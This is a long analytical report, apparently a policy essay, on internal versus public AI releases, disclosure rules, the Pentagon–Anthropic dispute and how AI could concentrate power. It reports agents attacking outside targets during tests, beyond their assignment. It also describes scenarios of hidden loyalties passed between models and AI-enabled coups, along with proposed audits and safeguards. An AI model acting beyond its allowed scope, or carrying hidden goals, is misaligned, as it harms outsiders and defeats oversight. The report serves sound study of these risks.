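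Public scores could still miss a gap between unreleased models. To check for one, METR or a similar group would need to repeat its investigation at OpenAI and Google, over the same months and with the same access. A sustained speedup at only one developer would be strong evidence of a widening lead.

Developers could also release the figures that Cunningham and colleagues had to guess, including how each developer divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The most informative experiment would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

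A self-sustaining loop would keep accelerating even if compute and staff stopped growing. If AI use kept rising but progress fell back to its old pace, developers would probably have run out of easy improvements, and followers would have time to find the same ones.

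## Whether keeping AI private or releasing it changes who gains

A developer that finishes a better model can keep it in-house, give it to chosen users, sell it to everyone or publish its weights. This choice determines who can use the model and how long only the developer can profit from it.

| Treatment | Who gains | For how long | Who can check the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret internal deployment | The developer and anyone it tells | Until it releases the model, a rival matches it or the secret leaks | Its own staff, and any officials or evaluators it lets in |
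| Restricted release | The developer and the users it chooses | Until general sale, or until a rival sells something similar | Chosen users and government testers, often under confidentiality |
| General sale | Customers, and the developer through its revenue | Until rivals push the price down or the developer withdraws the model | Anyone can test its answers, but not its weights or training |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware, including rivals | Permanently, though newer models soon overtake it | Anyone can examine and modify the weights, but usually not the training data |

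### What a private period is worth

In June, Anthropic estimated that the length of software tasks AI can do was doubling roughly every four months. At that pace, a developer that releases each model six months late has a private model that can do tasks about 2.8 times (2^(6/4)) as long as the public one can. If the public model can do tasks that take a person ten hours, the private one can do tasks that take 28 hours. The ratio would be about 1.3 for a six-week delay and 8 for a one-year delay.

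Some recent delays between staff getting a model and its public release have been closer to six weeks than six months. If Willison guessed correctly that OpenAI's staff got the model behind GPT-6 Astra in late July, they had it about six weeks before customers did. But a developer can also publish a model's results without releasing the model. In early September, an unreleased OpenAI system solved a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, according to *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* (Metz, 2026).

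The factor of 2.8 compares the developer with the public, not with its rivals. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all kept their models private for six months, none would gain an advantage over the others, but all three would be further ahead of everyone else.

Releasing a private model lets others use it, but the developer keeps the gains from having used it first. The most important of these is probably progress on a better successor. If the private model saves the developer a month of work on the next one, the developer still has that head start after release.

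A developer that knows how good its unreleased model is can also secure scarce chips early. It can predict demand for chips better than its suppliers can and sign contracts before prices rise. Suppose it rents a million chips for a year of continuous use at $2 an hour each, and the price rises to $3 once everyone has seen the model. The developer saves about $8.8 billion, and its rivals have to compete for the remaining chips.

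A private model can also find security flaws that its developer can fix in its own systems first, or make discoveries that will move markets. Its users can gain lasting credit for scientific results. The start-up that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture will still have been the first to prove it when everyone has the same model.

### The case against training in secret

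Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would be dangerous as well as profitable. In *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he expected that, by default, a leading company would use its best systems to automate its own research while the public knew little about them.

One objection to developing AI in secret is that very few people would be working on keeping it under control. A secret project has to rely on its own safety staff, who share an employer and many assumptions, and who may have only weeks to decide whether a warning sign matters. Thousands of outside researchers could spot their mistakes if they knew what the company knew. Another objection is that a few executives, and perhaps a few officials, would have powerful AI that courts, legislators and competitors couldn't respond to because they wouldn't know about it. In the worst case, exclusive access might help a small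 group take over a government.

Kokotajlo's remedy is transparency, which doesn't require a company to publish its weights or methods. In 2024, he and the policy writer Dean Ball proposed that developers disclose the capabilities of systems still in development, the goals they train those systems to have, and their reasons for thinking the systems are safe. They also proposed legal protection for whistleblowers.

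Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reached similar conclusions in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued that rules for AI focus on release, although developers use their most capable systems internally before then. They warned that AI systems doing research might pursue their own goals and pass them on to their successors, or that a company might use such systems to gain power without outsiders noticing until it is too late to respond.

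They pointed out that governments regulate other dangerous industries before anything is sold. A laboratory in the United States, for example, needs approval to hold certain pathogens even if it never sells anything. By analogy, they recommended that developers decide in writing who may use an unreleased system and for what, set up an internal board to oversee its use, share key facts with governments, and plan with them for emergencies.

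The events of 2026 support part of this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, and Anthropic's models breached three organisations during evaluations, so a model can harm outsiders without being released. But both developers eventually disclosed what had happened, so they were less secretive than Kokotajlo feared.

### Bostrom on openness

Openness can also be dangerous, although Bostrom thought most of it would be good for society in the short and medium term, because more people could use existing technology. His paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals.

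Bostrom worried about the last stage of developing very powerful AI. A leading developer that has published everything can't use its lead to make its system safe, because rivals can start from the same point and continue while it pauses. Openness therefore makes a small group less likely to monopolise the technology, but it also makes the winner more likely to have neglected safety. He considered openness about safety techniques and goals much easier to recommend than openness about code or capabilities.

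Whether openness helps on balance depends on which danger is greater. Someone who mainly fears a company seizing power should want more openness than someone who mainly fears losing control of AI. In Gan's model, companies that share every finding slow down, which conflicts with Bostrom's view of the race itself, but the model assumes that they share continuously and hide nothing.

A simpler argument for keeping models private is that early release helps attackers. An attacker needs only one flaw to break into a network, so defenders have to fix them all, and many hospitals and small firms take months to install an update. If both sides get a strong hacking model on the same day, the attackers can use it immediately. Giving it to defenders first gives them time to fix flaws before attackers have it.

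How much a restricted release helps defenders depends on how long it takes attackers to get a similar model. AISI found that open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. A restricted release can therefore give defenders about half a year before anyone can download a model of similar ability, or much less time if another company sells one sooner.

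### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, and that maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of them. Instead of selling the model, Anthropic gave it to about a dozen partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

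AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. It was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Later that month, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in two of ten. With so few attempts, a difference of one is too small to show that either model was better.

Anthropic's partners had only weeks before OpenAI sold the public a model of similar ability, GPT-5.5, with safeguards that criminals had to get past to misuse it. Those weeks were probably useful, because the partners could begin fixing flaws that Mythos Preview had already found. But one company can't give defenders a long head start if its closest rival is about to release an equally capable model.

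### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but the public version refused advanced cybersecurity requests. Only a small group of testers got the model's full abilities, though OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

OpenAI had good reason to be careful. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The Next Web reported that in a full simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders know this because OpenAI let AISI, a government institute, test a version that customers couldn't buy.

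Most customers lose little from this kind of restriction, since few of them need to break into networks. The developer can still earn money from everything else the model can do. But anyone who gets past the classifiers can use all of the model's abilities.

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June, then suspended it because of US government directives. By September it was selling a successor, Fable 5.1. The suspension shows that general sale can be reversed and that a government can decide whether customers keep a product their work depends on. The developer may still be able to use a suspended model internally, in which case a public model becomes private again.

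### Kimi K3 and the dispute over open weights

Nobody could suspend Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the same way, because Moonshot had published the model's weights. Users could also retrain it to remove its safeguards. In the tests by AISI and CAISI, it was the strongest open model on offensive cyber tasks.

Supporters of open weights think a model's risk should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers can already do. By that standard, Kimi K3 was less dangerous than its publication might suggest, because better closed models were already on sale. The US Commerce Department took a similar view in 2024, when it recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. But closed models come with account checks and monitoring, so a weaker open model without either could still be more useful to a criminal. The department also made its recommendation when open models could do far less.

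The two sides also disagree about who gains. A company that builds on Kimi K3 doesn't have to worry that its supplier will cut it off, as OpenAI decided to do to Cursor. Researchers can study the model without asking permission. American developers lose sales to it, which gives them a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. Chip and cloud companies have a reason to emphasise the benefits, since people need hardware to run open models.

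Open weights most benefit those who own computing hardware, because running a large model for many users takes expensive chips. Moonshot could also keep its next model in-house for as long as it liked.

### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

At the end of November, rumours spread that AI had broken RSA, an encryption method that protects bank accounts and much of the internet. What followed shows how a discovery made with unreleased models reaches some people long before others. Many people confused two separate findings.

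Anthropic published the first on 30 November. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude produced the results in four papers about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two new "post-quantum" standards. Cryptographers designed these standards to resist attacks by quantum computers. One paper described a new attack on the standards, and the other three supported the security of lattice cryptography.

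The attack is only theoretical because it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Anthropic had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government before publishing. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, criticises the speculation in the interim, including a story in *Nature*. A cryptic tweet had also pointed people to the website of a new group of expert reviewers, which promised a statement.

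The second finding is more serious. On 2 December, the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, joined two other US cyber offices in announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA listed several methods to remove in its guidance but didn't say that anyone had broken them.

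In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the cryptographic weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased AI models. They didn't explain how much of the work the models had done. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the post-quantum standards. This suggests that they affect older methods such as RSA or elliptic curves, but the companies didn't name any.

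The US government was told first, and it helped the companies decide what to disclose and when. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, was also briefed. Everyone else learned only that something was wrong. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the threat was real and separate from the lattice papers, according to techAU's *Bitcoin tanks to $42,000 after US encryption warnings spook crypto markets* (2026). Cloudflare's chief executive called it a big deal but couldn't give details, as International Business Times UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* (2026) reported.

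The companies won't say exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders can't work out how long the private period lasted. The companies have good reason to withhold the methods, which an attacker could use. The dates would help an attacker less than the methods would, and they would be much more useful for judging whether the companies and the government acted quickly.

### What early knowledge could have been worth

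Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell from above $59,000 on the afternoon of the NSA's warning to $48,260 two days later (Los Angeles Times, *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply*, 2026). Someone who knew the warning was coming and bet $100 million against bitcoin could have made about $18 million. The same person could also have profited by buying cybersecurity shares, which rose sharply that week (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026).

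None of these reports offers evidence that anyone did this. False rumours also moved prices, so a company or official who knew which rumours were false had an advantage too. One rumour was that OpenAI had proved a result that would undermine most cryptography, which an OpenAI scientist denied. Anthropic's shares had risen 15% amid the earlier rumours about RSA, according to Metz.

Intelligence agencies might gain more than traders. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. If an agency learned of a weakness before its targets did, it could read the messages it had stored, and upgrading afterwards wouldn't protect them. The NSA collects foreign communications and protects American ones, so it has reasons both to publicise a weakness and to keep it quiet. In this case it publicised that the weakness existed and urged people to upgrade.

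*NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes reports in the *New York Times* and *Financial Times* that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before the public warning. The *Times* reported that any further work would go to a small, separate team working closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this by 4 December. If it is true, one government now has an early view of research that affects everyone who uses the internet.

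The companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Two of them found weaknesses independently, which supports this argument but also suggests that secrecy won't last long. Both are using the time to protect their own systems, which they plan to finish moving to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. US agencies have until 2035 to complete their migration under an order signed in June.

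### Does restricted release protect the public or favour chosen firms?

Giving a model only to selected companies often benefits both the public and those companies. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft run software that billions of people use, so giving them Anthropic's Mythos Preview protected many people who had never heard of it. But Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also Anthropic's investors or suppliers, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could improve their products with a model that most of their smaller competitors couldn't get.

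The security argument is convincing when the chosen users maintain software that others depend on and the restriction ends once they have had time to fix it. It doesn't justify giving a start-up early access to prove a theorem. Such access may be a sensible way to test a model, but it is a commercial favour with no obvious safety benefit.

An application process, like the one for Mythos 5.2, is fairer than a list of partners, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies. A regulator or independent body could set the criteria, publish the names of those admitted and hear appeals. Such outside oversight would matter more as the gap between the restricted and public versions grew.

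### Rules that would shorten the private period

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already covers some internal use. Large developers must send the state's emergency office summaries, by default every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers.

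The summaries are confidential, however, and a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a new model until it releases the model to others. The European Union requires companies to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching a set amount of training compute. But its rules mainly concern models that companies put on the European market, and it is unclear how far they apply to models kept in-house.

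The most useful change would be to set disclosure deadlines from the date a developer begins relying on a model internally. The developer could be required to tell a regulator within two weeks and publish the model's test scores within three months, without revealing how it built the model. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, reports every three months would keep the longest task developers' private models can do to within about 1.7 times what the public knows about. People still wouldn't have the model, but they would know it existed and could prepare for it.

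Developers would object that rivals learn what is possible from published scores, knowledge that helped DeepSeek follow o1. This is a real drawback, and it may justify delaying the details of a few dangerous capabilities. The objection is weaker when the scores go to a regulator. Independent evaluators could check that the scores came from the company's best model, provided the company couldn't remove their main evidence before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's.

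People who find a security flaw usually tell the software's maintainer privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days. Replacing cryptography takes much longer, so the period would have to be longer too, but developers could give a regulator the date of each discovery and publish it once the danger had passed. They could also keep a list of everyone who knew and forbid those people from trading on the discovery. Investigators could then use the date and the list to check for suspicious trades, without first having to find out who knew.

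## Whether a technical lead can be turned into power over others

A developer could keep the world's best model to itself for a year and still have no power over anyone. To get its way when others resist, it has to turn the model into something they need or fear before they find a substitute or a defence.

### Economic power

To gain economic power, a developer has to become a supplier that its customers can't replace. Stead and Hobbs warn that a company in control of indispensable AI services could dictate terms and resist regulation. But a threat to cut off a customer is convincing only if the cutoff would hurt the customer more than the developer. A customer that can switch to a similar model within a month faces a month of disruption, while the developer may lose the revenue for good.

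Competing suppliers are the main obstacle to turning a technical lead into power over others. Rivals catch up quickly, so customers usually have an alternative. Governments can also tax the leading developer's profits or break it up. So far, developers have used this kind of power only on a small scale, as when OpenAI cut off Cursor.

### Cyber power

To turn its lead into power over others, a developer with the best hacking model would have to find flaws in important systems, break in unnoticed and keep its access long enough to use it. One break-in may be enough to steal secrets. Coercing a country would probably take access to many networks at once, and their owners could disconnect machines, restore backups or retaliate.

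AI can already break into computer networks. Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither case shows that an attacker could keep control of a government's networks once the government discovered the intrusion.

### Military power

To turn a technical lead into military power, the leader has to design better weapons, make them in large numbers and get soldiers or machines to use them. A company would also have to do this without its own government stopping it. Building factories and testing weapons usually take years, and a weaker country with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack.

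The US military used Claude in its January raid in Venezuela and in the war with Iran, according to TechSpot. Frontier models are evidently useful in war, but the United States was already much stronger than either opponent, so these cases don't show how much difference the model made. In both cases, the US government gave the orders and Anthropic only supplied the model.

### Political power and persuasion

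Political power requires winning over voters and officials, or getting around them. Courts, elections, journalists and opponents with their own AI could all prevent this. The best evidence concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

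The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversations did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

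AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. After eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. But when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and reply length, it only tied with the coached debaters. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

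These effects fall far short of political control. The participants had agreed to a conversation, which most voters wouldn't. If a campaign got 2% of voters to have one, using AI instead of an elite debater would move average opinion by less than 0.1 points. Hackenburg and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so they measured AI's advantage over people rather than one developer's advantage over another. An opposing party could also buy similar help.

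Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a developer could bias its chatbot's answers without having to find an audience, as a campaign must. Users and journalists could compare the answers with those of other chatbots, but they might miss a small bias.

### How AI could replace the people a ruler needs

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need spreads power through society, because people can refuse, strike or expose a plot. They think advanced AI could remove this need if it surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. No system can do all of this today.

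One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. Suppose an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a crisis. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. The robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would refuse. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

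A chief executive whose researchers were mostly AI systems could also tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until one of them was running military equipment. At present, this would take a lot of technical work by people who might object, and the deception that researchers have trained into models is easy to detect. Automation would remove the need for those people, and hidden loyalties might become harder to find, though Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that detection methods will improve too.

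Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman AI abilities, even if no army used autonomous weapons. Rising costs might reduce the number of leading developers. Within each developer, security rules might restrict the most dangerous models to a few executives or officials, and automation might reduce the number of researchers who need access. This small group could use AI to plan a conventional coup, break into military systems or secretly develop weapons. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, if each were as efficient as a human brain.

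These dangers reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI researchers could insert hidden loyalties into later models, and a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to get loyal systems past the people checking them. Having several leading developers lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. A ruler who took power this way might be very hard to remove, because strikes achieve little when machines can do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could also replace the supporters who helped with the coup.

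The argument that a technical lead can be turned into power over others depends on institutions giving AI real authority, and the people who would lose that authority have reasons to object. Even frontier developers still need their staff, though that could change quickly if AI's share of their research keeps growing as it did at Anthropic in 2026.

### Company heads and heads of state

The same AI would help a chief executive and a president in different ways, because they start with different kinds of power.

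| | Head of an AI company | Head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Already controls | The models and how the company trains them | The armed forces, police and civil service |
| Lacks | Legal authority and armed force | Direct control over how developers train AI |
| Most likely method | Hidden loyalties, or secretly built weapons | Openly loyal AI, introduced under existing authority |
| Who could resist | Employees, the board, rivals and the government | Courts, legislators, soldiers, voters and AI suppliers |

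A company head trying to seize power would have to overcome a state that already has an army, so they would probably need a much larger technical lead than someone who already leads the state. The attempt would also be easier to hide at first, because an order to change how the company trains its next model might look like ordinary research, and few people would see the order once AI did the work.

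A head of state has fewer steps to take to gain such power and could take many of them legally. Governments often lack the staff to use all their powers, but with cheap AI workers, a president could monitor opponents and enforce minor laws selectively against them. AI loyal to the president could replace officials who might have refused orders, including those who run elections. Forethought adds that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do.

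### What states and rivals can do

Many of these scenarios depend on other people responding too late. A developer's data centres are in some country and use its electricity. That country can tax, regulate or seize the company, or refuse to buy from it. For example, according to TechSpot, Anthropic had to reach an agreement with the US administration before it could resume selling Claude Fable 5.

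Foreign governments can threaten sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that states won't let a rival gain AI dominance if they can prevent it. A state could start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the rival's data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

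Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes a rival's threat to sabotage them more credible. But the rival would have to realise in time how capable the AI inside had become, which is difficult when the developer is using it internally. Destroying the chips wouldn't destroy the developer's knowledge, and attacking a nuclear power could start a war. Sabotage by foreign governments would also do little to help citizens whose own leader is using AI against them.

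Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that factories, armies and laws also change slowly. Even removing software can take months. In March, the Pentagon gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In late August, a government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

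### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That order came out of a dispute that tested how much power the US government and a leading developer have over each other. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

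On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company.

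A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared, which were mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. The Pentagon's supporters objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over how the technology is used.

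Anthropic had limited control over how the military used its models because its restrictions were only contractual. After delivering a model, it couldn't see what the military asked, change the model or shut it down. It could refuse new terms, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI made a new deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic's break with it, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

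The Pentagon's spending gave it little power over Anthropic. Their 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, which is about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. The California court blocked the measures on 26 March, so Anthropic's later growth doesn't show that a developer could survive a full boycott.

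The government also needed Anthropic. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites reporting that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it after the break. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, even though the government was arguing in court that the company was a security risk.

On 27 August, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, while the appeals judges held that the other law doesn't.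 They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation.

As a result, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from defence contracts, and contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. According to MeriTalk, contractors can still use it in other work, and other agencies can still buy it. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposes a rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant one.

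Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon could control the other. Anthropic refused a demand from the world's most powerful military and stayed in business, but it couldn't stop the military from using a competitor's model. Competition among developers let both sides walk away. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, the Pentagon would have had to accept its limits, do without the technology or force the company to cooperate.

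The courts protected Anthropic from the widest ban but were slow to reach a final decision. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and the appeals court was still considering its request in late November. Anthropic released several new models in the meantime.

### When the state takes control

A government that can force a developer to obey may prevent a company from seizing power, but it also gains power. If Hegseth had successfully used the Defense Production Act, the military would have had Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. A head of state who already commands the army would then also control a leading developer, and one of the few organisations able to refuse the government would no longer be able to do so.

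The government doesn't have to seize a company to get this result, since developers might learn to accept whatever it asks. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from speaking openly about the risks of AI.

The usual argument against letting AI companies limit military use of their models is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that control of the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. This is a good argument against letting Anthropic direct military operations, but a weaker one for letting the military do anything the law currently allows. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to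 address. Legislators could update the law and apply the same limits to every supplier, so that neither a company nor the Pentagon would decide them alone.

### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Forethought recommends that independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties. A secretly loyal model could behave well until it had a chance to act, so besides testing its behaviour, auditors would need to examine its internal workings, its training data, the code that produced it and records of who changed that code. They might still fail if the developer withheld evidence or had much better AI than they did.

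The Pentagon has also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors", in its memo justifying Anthropic's designation. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so changing suppliers doesn't solve the problem.

Developers also need rules for using AI internally. Forethought wants models to refuse to insert hidden loyalties or help anyone get around security, and wants companies to log and review how their staff use the models. Security has to apply to senior executives, who could otherwise demand a version of the model without safeguards. A chief executive who controlled the logs could delete them, so someone outside the company should probably hold a copy.

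Forethought recommends that governments buy AI from several independent developers, so that one hidden loyalty or security flaw can't affect a whole army, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Important orders could require approval from several senior officials, perhaps with a judge able to veto them. These approvals would slow the army down, which generals might accept for operations at home but not during a war.

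Having several suppliers can undermine another of Forethought's proposals, that developers write limits on government use into their contracts. When Anthropic insisted on such limits, the Pentagon turned to the company's competitors. These limits are much more likely to last if all the leading developers insist on them or the law requires them.

The remaining proposal is to share access among institutions. If the executive branch had AI that could find legal loopholes or plan a political strategy, legislators and oversight bodies would have it too. Forethought would prefer to give the public these general abilities as well, but then more people could misuse them. For hacking and weapons design, Forethought favours close monitoring by several parties over wide release.

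A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that other powerful people would resist some of the changes, and that many potential coup leaders would act only if they had an easy opportunity. Safeguards could prevent those opportunities, but they have to be in place before AI is capable enough to help with a coup.

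## Whether one project, many rivals or a shared pace would concentrate power least

The Pentagon had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers, so Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and the Pentagon could drop Anthropic. But the competition that protected them both also pushes developers to hurry. A single project without rivals could take its time, but nobody outside it would have an equally good system to check its work or resist it.

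Several developers under a common limit might avoid both problems. But someone would have to set and enforce the limit, and that role could become a source of power too.

| Arrangement | Who could check it | Pressure to hurry | How power could concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Courts, legislators and voters in that country | Low at home, perhaps high from abroad | The head of state controls both the army and the best AI |
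| One international project | Member governments | Low if every capable country joins | Whoever gains control of the project has no rival |
| Several competing developers | Rivals, customers and governments | High | One developer pulls ahead, or suppliers and investors gain power over all of them |
| Several developers under a common limit | The same groups, plus whoever enforces the limit | Lower, if developers can see that the others comply | The limit protects today's leaders, or its enforcer controls them all |

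### One project

In a 2024 essay for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered how merging Western developers would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They reached a clear conclusion only about the concentration of power.

A merger would end the race among Western companies, but China might see a single government-backed project as a military threat and speed up. The effect on security is also uncertain. One project would have fewer buildings and staff to protect, but it would be the most valuable target in the world. A government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

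Merging the West's frontier AI projects into one would almost certainly concentrate power further. The people running the merged project would have better AI than anyone else in the West, and they wouldn't have to sell it to stay in business. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that a merger would be a bad idea. They thought it more useful to improve whichever arrangement comes about, since a well-governed single project could be better than a badly governed group of rivals.

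The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the concern that merging AI developers into one national project would concentrate power. In such a project, Anthropic's executives could have resigned over mass surveillance, but they couldn't have kept the model from the people who wanted to use it.

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, are also reasons not to. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a country that was losing the race might attack before its rival finished. Racing would also make the winner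 more likely to lose control of its AI. Even if the winner kept control, its government might gain so much power over its citizens that democracy wouldn't survive.

Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. Each country would rather see both hold back than win a dangerous race, but will race if it expects the other to. Their argument depends on governments taking the dangers seriously. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and deter an attack would still want to build it first.

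An international project could remove the reason to race if the United States and China both joined and neither kept a secret project at home. Member governments could require joint approval for important decisions. But all the checks would be inside one organisation. If one member or the project's managers got around them, no outside developer could offer an alternative.

### Many rivals

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition, alongside progress and choice. The quick turnover at the top of the rankings supports the point about power, at least for power among companies.

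Rivals check one another only while they are close in capability and independent enough to act differently. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are close in capability, but Google sells computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company. Competition does little to limit power inside each company, and it can make developers hurry, as in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

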